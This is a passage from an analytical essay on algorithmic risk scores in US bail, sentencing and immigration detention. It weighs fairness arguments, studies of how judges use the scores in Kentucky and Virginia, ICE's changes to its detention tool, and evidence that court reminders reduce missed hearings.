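Green draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin, who had each struggled with a similar dilemma. In Minow's version, treating everyone the same can "freeze in place the past consequences of differences", while special treatment can stigmatise the people it is meant to help. Green's example is college admissions. A university that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores carries forward the inequality between their schools, and one that makes allowances faces lawsuits. All three writers conclude that the dilemma looks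 insoluble only because people take as given what made the applicants unequal and how much of a person's life depends on getting in.

### Mayson on judges and equal error rates

If a court convinced by Green's argument discarded the score and let judges decide, Mayson thinks little would change, because the problem lies in prediction itself. Any prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past, so an unequal past produces an unequal forecast. Judges who estimate risk by intuition consider the same things as the algorithm, above all criminal record, and they also have their own prejudices, which are harder to inspect than a formula. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror and considers intuition a cloudier one than the algorithm.

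She cites a 2016 review which found that structured risk assessments in American probation and parole were more accurate and reliable than unstructured ones. She also reports contrary evidence, including an experiment in which untrained people predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, and she warns that a bad algorithm can do damage on a larger scale than a bad judge. Her conclusion that intuition probably produces more racial disparity is reasonable, but the evidence is inconclusive. It also doesn't rebut Green, who rejects a return to the old system too.

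Mayson is just as critical of attempts to equalise error rates. With equal false positive rates, people who will not reoffend would get the same treatment whatever their race. But the court does not yet know who will reoffend, only how risky each defendant is. To equalise the error rates, it might have to give equally risky defendants different labels because of their race. She regards this as giving up on risk assessment while pretending to improve it.

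That objection does not apply to a perfect score. If the score predicted every outcome correctly, equal treatment for equal risk would be the same as equal treatment for equal outcomes, and the labels would still be 500 and 300. There would be no disagreement left about how to measure fairness, only the question of what a court may do with a true prediction. Mayson and Green are fairly close on that question. Mayson would have courts respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible.

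### Who pays for equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel start from the costs and benefits of detention. Let c be the cost of detaining someone, b the benefit of preventing a crime, and r the chance that the person will commit one if released. Detention then does more good than harm when

r × b ≥ c, or r ≥ c/b

If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the best policy is to detain every defendant whose risk of committing one is above 25 percent and release the rest, whatever their race. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences, so a single threshold produces a higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

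To equalise the false positive rates with the least overall harm, a court would need a detention threshold of 17 percent risk for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. (The 2018 text prints these figures the other way round, which contradicts its explanation that white defendants would face the stricter rule.) The court would then jail a white defendant with a 20 percent risk but release a Black defendant with a 28 percent risk. This harms white defendants, because some would be jailed when their risk is too low to make detention worthwhile. It can also harm Black communities, because most victims of violence know their attacker and the extra releases would put people in the same neighbourhoods at risk.

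A developer could also equalise false positive rates by making the score less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into increasingly large groups and gave everyone in a group its average score. Before the merging, a randomly chosen Black defendant who reoffended had a 76 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one who did not. The false positive rates became equal only when that chance had fallen to 57 percent, barely better than a coin toss. The paper uses the phrase "simply unlucky" for the Black defendants still in jail at that point.

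Mayson draws a similar warning from a study by Richard Berk, who adjusted data on juveniles so that equal shares of Black and white youths were forecast to be rearrested for violence. The algorithm then missed 92 percent of the violent rearrests of white juveniles and 98 percent of those of Black juveniles. Violent rearrests are rare and hard to predict under any rule, so the adjustment may not explain all of these misses. But the base rate was higher among Black juveniles and most violence occurs within one racial group, so Black victims would have suffered more of the harm. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism to most formal definitions of fairness. They find that enforcing such definitions typically leads to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other available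 policy would do better on every goal.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to equalise error rates. They weaken the perfect-predictor argument much less, because it doesn't require equal error rates, and by 2022 Green himself considered equal error rates inadequate. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped produce the difference in reoffending, but unlike Green, they think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately reflecting that difference.

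Their calculation can also account for past injustice. It assumes that detention does the same harm whoever is detained, but they concede that jailing Black defendants might harm society more, which could justify separate thresholds. If detaining someone from group A did one and a half times as much harm, perhaps because so many of the group's parents and wage earners were already in jail, the threshold for that group would rise from 25 to 37.5 percent, and the risk estimates would not change.

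### Public safety

The simplest reply to Green is that acting on accurate predictions prevents crimes. A court with a perfectly accurate risk score could bring group A's detentions down to group B's level only by releasing 200 people it knew would each commit a crime, often against someone who lives nearby. Those victims may well have suffered the same segregation and bad schools as the offender, so a concern for historical injustice gives no obvious reason to put the offender's interests before theirs.

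Green answers that risk assessments leave out the harms of detention, including guilty pleas, lost jobs and effects on families. They forecast only crime, over six months to two years, and since a person in jail can't commit crimes on the street, release always looks like the dangerous choice. Green cites a cost-benefit analysis which found that detaining people on the basis of risk alone can leave society worse off. He adds that jail makes people more likely to offend later. Dobbie and his co-authors found that this increase offset the crime that detention prevented before trial, leaving no detectable net effect.

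The strength of the safety argument depends on the predicted crime. A perfect score might correctly predict that Ruth will shoplift again before her trial. Jailing her for two months to prevent that theft would be hard to justify, but so would releasing a man who is certain to attack his former partner. A tool that predicts every kind of offence would label both of them "high risk".

### The score and the penalty

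Green says that detention punishes people for their circumstances, but Mayson's account of risk suggests that detaining someone for being risky is more carefully described as asking them to give up their freedom for other people's safety. Only blame, a moral judgement about what a person has freely chosen to do, can justify punishment. Risk is an estimate of what will happen, and a victim of circumstances can be as risky as a ruthless manipulator. A court that detains someone for being risky therefore has no grounds for treating that person as guilty. The person may have done nothing wrong, and asking them to give up their freedom is harder to defend if injustice made them risky.

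The score may do some harm of its own. Mayson worries that crime prediction gives a scientific gloss to the stereotype of Black criminality, and Green that it makes a product of discrimination look like a natural fact. Neither of them measures this effect. The harm of jail is easier to trace. If everyone with a high-risk label spends D days in jail and everyone else spends none, the difference between the groups in average days per defendant is

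gap = D × (h_A − h_B)

where h is the share of each group with the label. With D = 30, the imperfect score gives 30 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 15 days. The perfect score gives 30 × (0.50 − 0.30), or 6 days. Better engineering removes nine days of the gap and can't remove the rest without making errors on purpose.

The remaining six days come from two causes outside the software, and Green would intervene at both. The first is the difference in base rates, which is "upstream" of the decision. If both groups offended at the same rate, the gap would be zero. The second is the penalty, which is "downstream". A county that cut detention from 30 days to 5 would reduce the gap from six days to one while using the same score.

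## From score to decision: cut-offs, recommendations and judges

That calculation assumes that courts jail everyone labelled high-risk and release everyone else. American courts seldom apply scores so automatically. Someone chooses which scores count as high, someone decides what courts should do with people in each risk band, and a judge then accepts or ignores that advice.

Much of the optimism about risk scores comes from a simulation that skipped these steps. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated what would have happened if an algorithm had made bail decisions instead of New York City's judges. It too relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges to fill in the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how the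 lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can use the algorithm to pick the riskiest ten of them for jail, then compare the crimes committed by the remaining 80 with those committed by the strict judge's 80.

The algorithm's choices could have cut jailing by the 42 percent that Albright cites, or cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail. Every category of crime would have fallen, including violent crime, and a court could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. But nearly all the places that adopted risk scores still left the decision to judges.

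### Cut-offs and recommendations

A decision framework is the policy that turns a score into a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) describes one from a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the country to use a pretrial score. The city's tool gives each defendant up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest. It then converts each total to a band from 1 to 6, and the two bands together determine the recommendation in the judge's report.

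| Recommendation | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Release without conditions | 25% |
| Release with regular phone check-ins | 11% |
| Release with regular check-ins in person | 48% |
| No release | 16% |

The city's choice of jail for the top band does not follow from the data. The framework is only advisory. It never recommends money bail, yet the city's judges impose it in about 47 percent of cases.

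Kentucky's legislators set the cut-off at 14 points, so they recommended release without money bail in 90 percent of cases, although judges had been granting it in just under a third. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. With a cut-off of 2, the legislators would have recommended money bail more often than judges were already setting it. The points table and its calibration would have been the same with all three cut-offs.

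Ruth, with 13 points, qualifies under the actual rule but would not under a cut-off of 4. She could also lose the recommendation if the pretrial officer couldn't reach her employer to verify her job, because the extra point would make her high-risk.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Legislators in Kentucky and Virginia adopted risk scores with the stated aim of locking up fewer people. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared what the recommendations would have achieved if judges had followed them with what actually happened.

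If Kentucky's judges had followed the new recommendation in every case, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge released 37 percent of these defendants without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two times in three. Some judges followed it for more than 70 percent of eligible defendants and others almost never did, so Ruth's prospects depended heavily on which judge decided her case.

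Virginia used its score later in the process, at sentencing. The state had lengthened sentences for violent offenders and abolished most early release, and legislators worried that prisons would overflow. They asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so judges could divert them from jail or prison. Diversion usually meant probation or a community sanction, though for someone facing prison it could mean a shorter term in jail.

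Virginia adopted the tool statewide in 2002. Full compliance would have raised the diversion rate among eligible offenders by up to a quarter, but it fell from 34 to 33 percent. The share sent to jail or prison rose from 81 to 82 percent. The strictest judges diverted about 20 percent of the people the tool rated low-risk, and the most lenient diverted almost 70 percent.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to the score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. As a result, there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the article (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just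 missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges had moved jail time from people with low scores to people with high ones without changing the total. They also seemed to rely on the score less over time.

Many of the departures concerned age. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and the judges followed that tradition. In the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a judge who released a risky 19-year-old would appear to have made a bad forecast, but the judge may have forecast the risk correctly and thought that jail was wrong for someone so young. Kleinberg's team allowed for some other aims, such as a special concern about violent crime or racial inequality. But Stevenson and Doleac suspect that research of this kind has overestimated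 how often judges mispredict, and therefore the potential benefit of better predictions.

The two states' results support part of the critics' case, since an engineer could have perfected either score without getting many more people out of jail. But they also weaken the claim that such tools are to blame for the size of the jail population. The tools barely changed it, so they are hard to blame unless they discouraged another reform that would have done more.

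### A recommendation without a new prediction

Albright found that such advice had a large effect on judges in Kentucky, though they can appear to disregard it. The study used a natural experiment that the state's 2011 law accidentally created. Officers calculated risk from the same points table before and after June, but low and moderate levels now came with a recommendation and high levels did not. If judges' treatment of the two groups diverged in June, the likely cause was the recommendation, not new information about risk.

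Across some 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about half from the starting level of 31 percent.

Albright also looked at the cut-off, where defendants with 13 and 14 points have nearly the same risk. After June 2011, defendants just below the line got release without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. Some of that gap had causes other than the recommendation. A judge hears "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and defendants with 14 points are noticeably more likely to have a prior felony conviction. Both differences existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16 percent of defendants with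 14 points got release without money bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40 percent.

The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which some judges may not have asked about before, so part of the measured effect could have come from the label rather than the recommendation. Albright therefore measured the label's effect at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. It was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If judges who newly heard the label reacted like the others, judges had already been using it in about 80 percent of cases (7.9/9.9). Adjusting for the other 20 percent puts the recommendation's effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

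For a defendant with Ruth's 13 points, the chance of release without money bail rose from about 18 percent to about 28 percent. That is a large relative increase, but more than seven in ten people with her score still faced money bail or detention.

The large effect on bail orders and the small effect on releases are compatible, mainly because Albright measured whether judges required money bail, while Stevenson and Doleac measured whether defendants were released. Before the reform, judges spared only about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants money bail, yet about 63 percent were released. The samples are not identical, but roughly a third of these defendants must have got out by paying. A judge who stopped requiring money from that group helped them without increasing the number released.

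The same law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. People accused of minor offences are usually the easiest to release, so keeping them out of jail may have lowered the release rate among those police still arrested. For this reason, Albright left these offences out of the sample. The recommendation may also have lost some of its influence after June 2013, when Albright's data end.

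### What judges have to lose

Why would a recommendation change a judge's mind if it contains no new prediction? Albright's explanation is that it changes who gets the blame. When a released defendant commits a crime, the public can see that the judge made a mistake. When a judge jails someone who would have behaved perfectly well, nobody ever finds out. In Albright's model a judge therefore asks for money bail when

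P(detained) × cost of detaining < P(misconduct) × blame for misconduct

The first probability is the chance that the defendant can't pay bail and stays in jail. The second is the chance of misconduct, meaning that the defendant, released without money bail, misses court or is arrested again. Suppose the first is 50 percent and the second is 20 percent. If the judge gives detention a weight of 2 and blame for misconduct a weight of 6, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.2, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. The judge can then point to the law if the defendant misses court or is arrested again, so the weight on blame falls to 4. The right side drops to 0.8 and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, although the estimated risk of misconduct is still 20 percent.

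Albright tested this on people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label gave judges no new information. Yet their rate of release without money bail rose from 66 percent by 14 or 15 percentage points. This suggests that judges weren't merely learning about risk from the label. It doesn't prove that they were afraid of blame, because a judge might also follow a recommendation out of respect for the legislature.

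Judges have reasons to fear the consequences of leniency. Stevenson and Doleac count 29 states, including Kentucky, that elect their trial judges, and cite research showing that judges pass harsher sentences as re-election approaches. In Virginia, the legislature appoints judges and decides whether to reappoint them. In interviews for the Virginia study, many judges mentioned that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

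Virginia had a separate risk score for sex offenders and allowed judges to use it only to lengthen the sentences of high-risk offenders. Average sentences for sex offenders nevertheless fell, because judges became more lenient with those who had low scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have done this because they could cite a low score to defend releasing someone. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

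This protection covers only judges who follow the tool's recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default that the decision-maker has a reason not to overrule. One example is a judge who is reluctant to release a defendant with a high-risk assessment. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. One complaint was that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

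### Different defendants, same score

A score can be calibrated by race and still lead to unequal treatment if judges follow its advice more readily for some defendants than for others. Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that Kentucky judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in pretrial release increased as a result. A statewide gap like this could arise even if no individual judge treated defendants differently by race, because Kentucky's judges varied enormously in how often they followed the recommendation. If those who followed it more often tended to work in whiter counties, white defendants would benefit more. An audit of the points table would not detect differences in how judges respond to the recommendations, whether within one judge's cases or between counties.

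Among Virginia offenders with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, Black offenders got sentences about 13 percent longer than others, and young offenders got sentences about 23 percent shorter, after adjusting for which judge heard the case (Stevenson and Doleac 2023, online appendix). The 2019 version of the article reports no sign that the score widened racial disparities statewide. But disparities grew in the courts that relied on the score most, partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white offenders with high scores.

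Poverty can have a similar effect. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with an estimated likelihood of reoffending and some without. For affluent defendants, the estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5 to 44.4 percent. For poorer defendants, it raised the probability from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. One plausible explanation is that the estimate leads judges to see poverty as a source of danger rather than as a hardship that deserves some sympathy.

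Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) ran an online experiment with laypeople for *Disparate Interactions*. Participants who saw a risk score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate their own predictions or the score were. The score also influenced them unequally, leading them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Online participants don't have a judge's experience or fear of losing an election, so the experiment is better evidence about how people read scores than about how courts use them.

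A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closer to settling that. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) compared cases randomly assigned to include the Public Safety Assessment with cases in which the court did not receive it. In the early data, the assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions overall, to defendants' later behaviour or to racial gaps. There were tentative signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. Because of the randomisation, other changes in the law cannot explain the weak overall effect, whereas they might in Kentucky.

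### Binding judges to the score

If judges make poor use of good predictions, a state could limit their discretion. Stevenson and Doleac think a risk score is unlikely to lead to reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations.

The strongest evidence for tighter rules comes from the mid-Atlantic city. Its judges detained about 12 percent of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released more than half of those it recommended detaining. For every 1,000 defendants, they detained about 100 of the 840 recommended for release and fewer than 80 of the 160 recommended for detention, so more than half of the people they detained had been recommended for release.

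A judge might depart from the tool because she prefers to release fewer people, or because she thinks its risk ratings are wrong. To test only the judges' ability to tell who was risky, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they compared how often those people missed court or were arrested again with how often the 80 percent whom the tool rated safest would have done so. They estimated the missing outcomes of jailed defendants by extrapolating from other judges, much as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York.

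On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The overrides of the judges who did worse than the tool also widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so these judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness.

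The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the tool on accuracy and generally on racial fairness too. They were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement. They seemed to make good use of information the tool lacked, which might include a defence lawyer's account of the defendant's ties to the community. The weaker judges were more easily distracted. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants.

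A strict rule would improve on most of these judges but lose what the best ones add. The city could give more freedom to judges with a good record, but defendants might reasonably object if their right to an individual hearing depended on which judge they got. The comparison also relies on arrest records, so a rule that outperforms the judges can still reproduce any bias in policing.

The case for binding judges to recommendations is weaker at sentencing. The law lets a bail judge in that city consider only the risk of misconduct, but a sentencing judge may also consider blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed Virginia's recommendations, and found that it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. The 2019 version of their paper estimated that, in practice, the score had raised young offenders' chance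 of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and their relative sentence length by 12 percent. With full compliance, the increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent.

Even the fall in incarceration depends on the definition of compliance, because Virginia's recommendations did not specify an exact sentence for everyone. Stevenson and Doleac test four definitions in their appendix. The changes in sentence length below are approximate conversions from their logarithmic estimates.

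| Sentencing rule | Change in chance of jail or prison | Change in sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison for anyone low-risk | −19 points | −40% |
| For low-risk offenders, no time if the guidelines suggest jail and 12 months in jail if they suggest prison | −7 points | −12% |
| The same 12-month rule, with high-risk offenders getting the average sentence for their score and guideline | +5 points | −20% |
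| No time for anyone low-risk, with high-risk offenders getting that average | −7 points | −51% |

Combining the 12-month rule with average sentences sends more people to jail, probably because averaging removes the option of probation. If half of the high-risk offenders with the same score got probation and the other half got ten months in jail, the rule would give all of them five months. Whoever wrote the rule would be deciding whether those people went to jail, and could not use the score to choose between versions of the rule.

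Virginia's score was not a very strong basis for a rule binding judges to it. In pairs of one offender who reoffended and one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score only about 58 percent of the time. A more elaborate model built by Stevenson and Doleac, which used many more facts and the offender's race, was right 59 percent of the time. They attribute some of this low accuracy to the similarity of the offenders, all convicted of low-level nonviolent offences. Still, judges bound by this score would often lock up the wrong person out of such a pair.

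### The immigration agency's tool

A rule that binds the people who decide cases also gives more power to whoever writes the rule. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people facing deportation, is an example. Since 2013 its officers have used an automated tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, that rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. When detention is not mandatory, regulations require officers to decide case by case on those two grounds. Koulish and Evans (2020) explain in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* that the tool could originally recommend release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor.

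ICE removed bond from the tool's possible recommendations in February 2015, under President Obama. In June 2017, under President Trump, it also removed release, even for people rated low on both risks. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued for the agency's records, says the altered program recommends detention for all immigrants. This slightly overstates the change, since the tool could still refer a case to a supervisor. But Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, reports that ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds, after which the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

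Because the change took effect on a single day, 5 June 2017, Hausman could compare decisions just before and just after it. The share of people whom ICE released, outright or on bond, fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Officers did little to compensate for the tool now recommending detention for people it would earlier have recommended releasing. When officers did favour release, supervisors were more likely than before to overrule them.

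ICE officers complied when they were pushed toward detention, unlike Kentucky's judges, who resisted a push toward leniency. Their jobs explain part of the difference, since judges are independent and ICE officers answer to supervisors. But the direction of the advice also mattered within ICE. Before 2017, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release people but almost none of the recommendations to detain them. A binding rule might therefore need to be much stricter to produce releases than to produce detentions.

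ICE could change the outcome without altering any fact about the person in custody. Koulish and Evans list four settings that the agency adjusted over the years: the points for each factor, the severity rating of each crime, the thresholds between low, medium and high risk, and the recommendation for each combination of risks. An auditor who tested only whether the risk ratings were accurate could miss a change to the recommendations, such as the one that eliminated release. The 2017 revision also changed the flight-risk scores, and Hausman can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of removing the release recommendation.

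Some changes to the software followed decisions that staff were already making. In New York, officers began to reject the tool's advice in February 2017, shortly after Trump took office and four months before ICE rewrote the tool. An earlier revision, in December 2013, had also brought it closer to what supervisors were already deciding. Outsiders had little chance to object, because the method stayed secret until Evans and Koulish obtained it and published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). Hausman suggests that an agency should make a change like this as openly as any other change of policy. Kentucky's legislators set their cut-off openly, in a statute.

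## How a prediction tool narrows the problem to individuals

Developers choose to have a tool assess one person at a time when they lay out their data with one row per defendant. Kentucky's legislators could have set their cut-off at any score from 0 to 24, and ICE could rewrite its recommendations overnight, but neither change would alter that choice.

The layout limits what an analysis can find. If no bus goes to a county's courthouse and hearings can take all day, every defendant is more likely to miss court. A regression like the one behind Kentucky's points table starts from a constant that is the same for everyone, then adjusts it for facts that differ between defendants. The constant includes the effects of both conditions. Neither gets points, however many missed hearings it causes, because it doesn't help to tell one defendant from another. Points go to facts such as Kentucky's "no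 verified means of support", which may predict missed hearings partly because people without money can't pay for a taxi.

Some tools collect information about places but treat it as a characteristic of the individual. Green notes that the COMPAS interview includes the question "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?" and that another tool rates individuals on "Community Disorganization".

The tool also narrows the remedies in the same way. The score goes to a judge, who can jail or release a defendant but can't change a bus route. According to the American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, most items in the three most common pretrial tools are static, meaning they describe things a defendant can't change, such as criminal history. These limits are in place before anyone tests the tool for fairness. This problem is also separate from population inequity, since the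 bus would still be missing if every group offended at the same rate.

### Five abstraction traps

In computer science, abstraction means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit misleads researchers who work on fairness. They see fairness as a property of a whole institution, such as a court system, so it makes little sense to call software fair on its own. They identify five resulting mistakes, which they call traps.

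| Trap | The mistake | Applied to a pretrial score |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair | Developers guarantee a small racial gap in the labels but leave out the judge, who may ignore some labels |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail | A county adopts a score built on another state's defendants, courts and policing |
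| Formalism | Taking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of fairness | A court cites equal error rates as proof of fairness, though defendants can't challenge their scores |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes the people and values around it | Judges who see a risk score in every case begin to care less about aims that have no number |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer involves technology | A county buys a score to deal with missed hearings before it has tried sending reminders |

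The Kentucky and Virginia cases discussed earlier are examples of the framing trap, but the most relevant trap here is solutionism. A team that begins with a score can keep widening its model to include judges, jails and police, but because it started from the technology, it never has occasion to ask whether anyone should build the score. Selbst and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who found that people sometimes end a dispute over a technology by redefining the problem as one the technology already solves.

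They advise designers to draw the boundary of the system around at least one social element as well as the software. They concede that nobody could include everything, and that trying would destroy the benefits of abstraction. The advice is sensible, but the result depends on which element a team picks. A team that adds the judge will still be studying what to do with risky defendants, while one that adds the court's own paperwork may discover another reason people miss hearings.

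### Why people miss court

Ruth, the invented defendant with 13 points, got 2 of them for a court date she missed some years ago. Kentucky's table gives the same 2 points whether a defendant fled the state, forgot the date, couldn't find a babysitter or missed the only bus. A judge who sees the missed date as a sign of risk may demand money bail. If the court treated it as a practical problem, it could send reminders, pay for transport or provide childcare.

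Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested how much of the problem is simply that people are unaware. They worked with New York City on criminal summonses, which police issue for the lowest-level offences, such as drinking from an open container or trespassing in a park. Recipients have to appear in court 60 to 90 days later. Historically, about 40 percent did not appear, and the court then issued a warrant for their arrest.

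The city's old summons form had plenty of space for the recipient's height, weight and hair colour. The court date was near the bottom, below the police officer's details, and the warrant was mentioned only on the back. The researchers helped to redesign the form, putting the date and place of the hearing at the top and a warning about the warrant in bold on the front. Officers switched to the new form at different times in 2016, as they used up their old pads or supervisors handed out new ones, so the researchers could compare the last people to get an old form from a given officer with the first to get a new one. The new form cut the rate of missed hearings by 6.2 percentage points from 47 percent, a relative fall of 13 percent.

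A second study added text messages. Officers collected phone numbers from 23,243 people who had received the new form, and the researchers randomly assigned them to get either no texts or three, sent seven days, three days and one day before the hearing.

| Message | Reduction in missed hearings, from 37.9% |
|---|---|
| Date, place and a prompt to plan the trip | 6.0 points |
| Date, place and a warning about the warrant | 8.9 points |
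| A mix of both | 9.9 points |
| Average of all messages | 8.0 points |

The average reduction was 21 percent. The researchers estimate that the form and the texts together prevented at least 30,000 warrants in about three years, and that about 20,000 people who would otherwise have had an open warrant had their cases dismissed. The new form costs no more to print than the old one.

These are large effects for such small changes, and they show that part of what a pretrial tool would record as a defendant's risk came from the court's own forms. But the people in these trials had not been arrested and did not face bail, so the effects could differ for someone with Ruth's charges. Only about 11 percent of recipients gave a phone number, and these people were already slightly more likely to attend. Even with texts, about 30 percent missed court. Some of them may have lacked transport or childcare,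 which a text can't provide and these trials did not test.

Fishbane and colleagues also asked why so few courts had tried this. In an online experiment, people judged missed court dates to be more deliberate than most other failures to act, such as missing a doctor's appointment or not paying a bill. For missed court dates, only 43 percent preferred reminders or clearer forms to stiffer penalties, compared with 65 percent for the other failures. In another experiment, support for reminders and clearer forms rose from 63 to 82 percent when participants first wrote down one way a person might miss court by accident. Without this prompt, 89 percent of prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers favoured the gentler measures, though the sample may have been unusually reform-minded. The habit of looking for the cause in the defendant evidently predates software, which expresses it as a score.

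### Individual and population remedies

The redesigned form is a population remedy, meaning a change to conditions that everyone shares, while detaining the people with the highest scores is an individual remedy. In a hypothetical county with 1,000 defendants, 100 have a 60 percent chance of missing court and 900 have a 30 percent chance. If the county releases them all, it can expect 60 + 270 = 330 missed hearings. Jailing the 100 high-risk people would prevent 60 of these. If the county instead texted all the defendants and reduced missed hearings by 21 percent, as New York's texts did, it would prevent about 69 without jailing anyone.

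The texts prevent more missed hearings than jailing does because most missed hearings in the county involve moderate-risk defendants, who far outnumber high-risk ones. But if 300 defendants were high-risk, jailing them would prevent 180 missed hearings and the texts only 82, though 120 of the 300 people jailed would have come to court anyway.

Remedies applied to a whole population can leave large inequalities in place. More than half of New York's summonses went to people in the poorest 30 percent of census tracts, and Fishbane and colleagues accept that reminders do not change this. They found signs that the text reminders worked better for poorer people, with a reduction of 12.5 points in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and 6.4 points elsewhere. Yet people in neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents were less likely to give a phone number, either because they distrusted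 the police or because officers asked them less often.

### Zombie predictions

A county could both use a score and send reminders, but if the reminders work, they can make the score wrong. *Danger Ahead* (2018), by Logan Koepke and David Robinson, uses the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that courts keep using after a reform even though they are based on data from before it. Such forecasts describe how defendants behaved when the court gave them less help.

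Suppose developers found that 38 percent of defendants with a certain score missed court, and the county recommends money bail for anyone whose risk is above 35 percent. The county then starts sending text reminders, and the rate for these defendants falls to 30 percent. They are now below the county's limit, but the score still reflects the old rate, so the judge still sees a recommendation for bail.

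Texts can also change how defendants rank by risk. Suppose a defendant from a poor neighbourhood has a 40 percent chance of missing court and one from a richer neighbourhood has a 35 percent chance. If texts lower these chances by 12.5 and 6.4 points respectively, as they did on average in New York, the results are 27.5 and 28.6 percent. The defendant with the higher original score is now slightly more likely to attend. A fairness test on the old data would not detect this, because nobody in those data received a text.

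Developers can refit the score after a reform, and good ones do, but they have to wait until enough post-reform cases have closed. Because of the selective labels problem, they also can't see how jailed defendants would have responded to a reminder. Refitting also leaves old records in place. Ruth may have missed her hearing because a badly designed form hid the date, and a table that counts earlier missed dates would keep counting it against her after the court had fixed the form. How much this matters in a given county depends on how far the help has lowered the risk and how recently developers updated the score.

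### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools are a useful test of individual prediction because a high risk score is supposed to bring a student help. Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The software estimated each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, family income and school size. It labelled about 11 percent of students high-risk.

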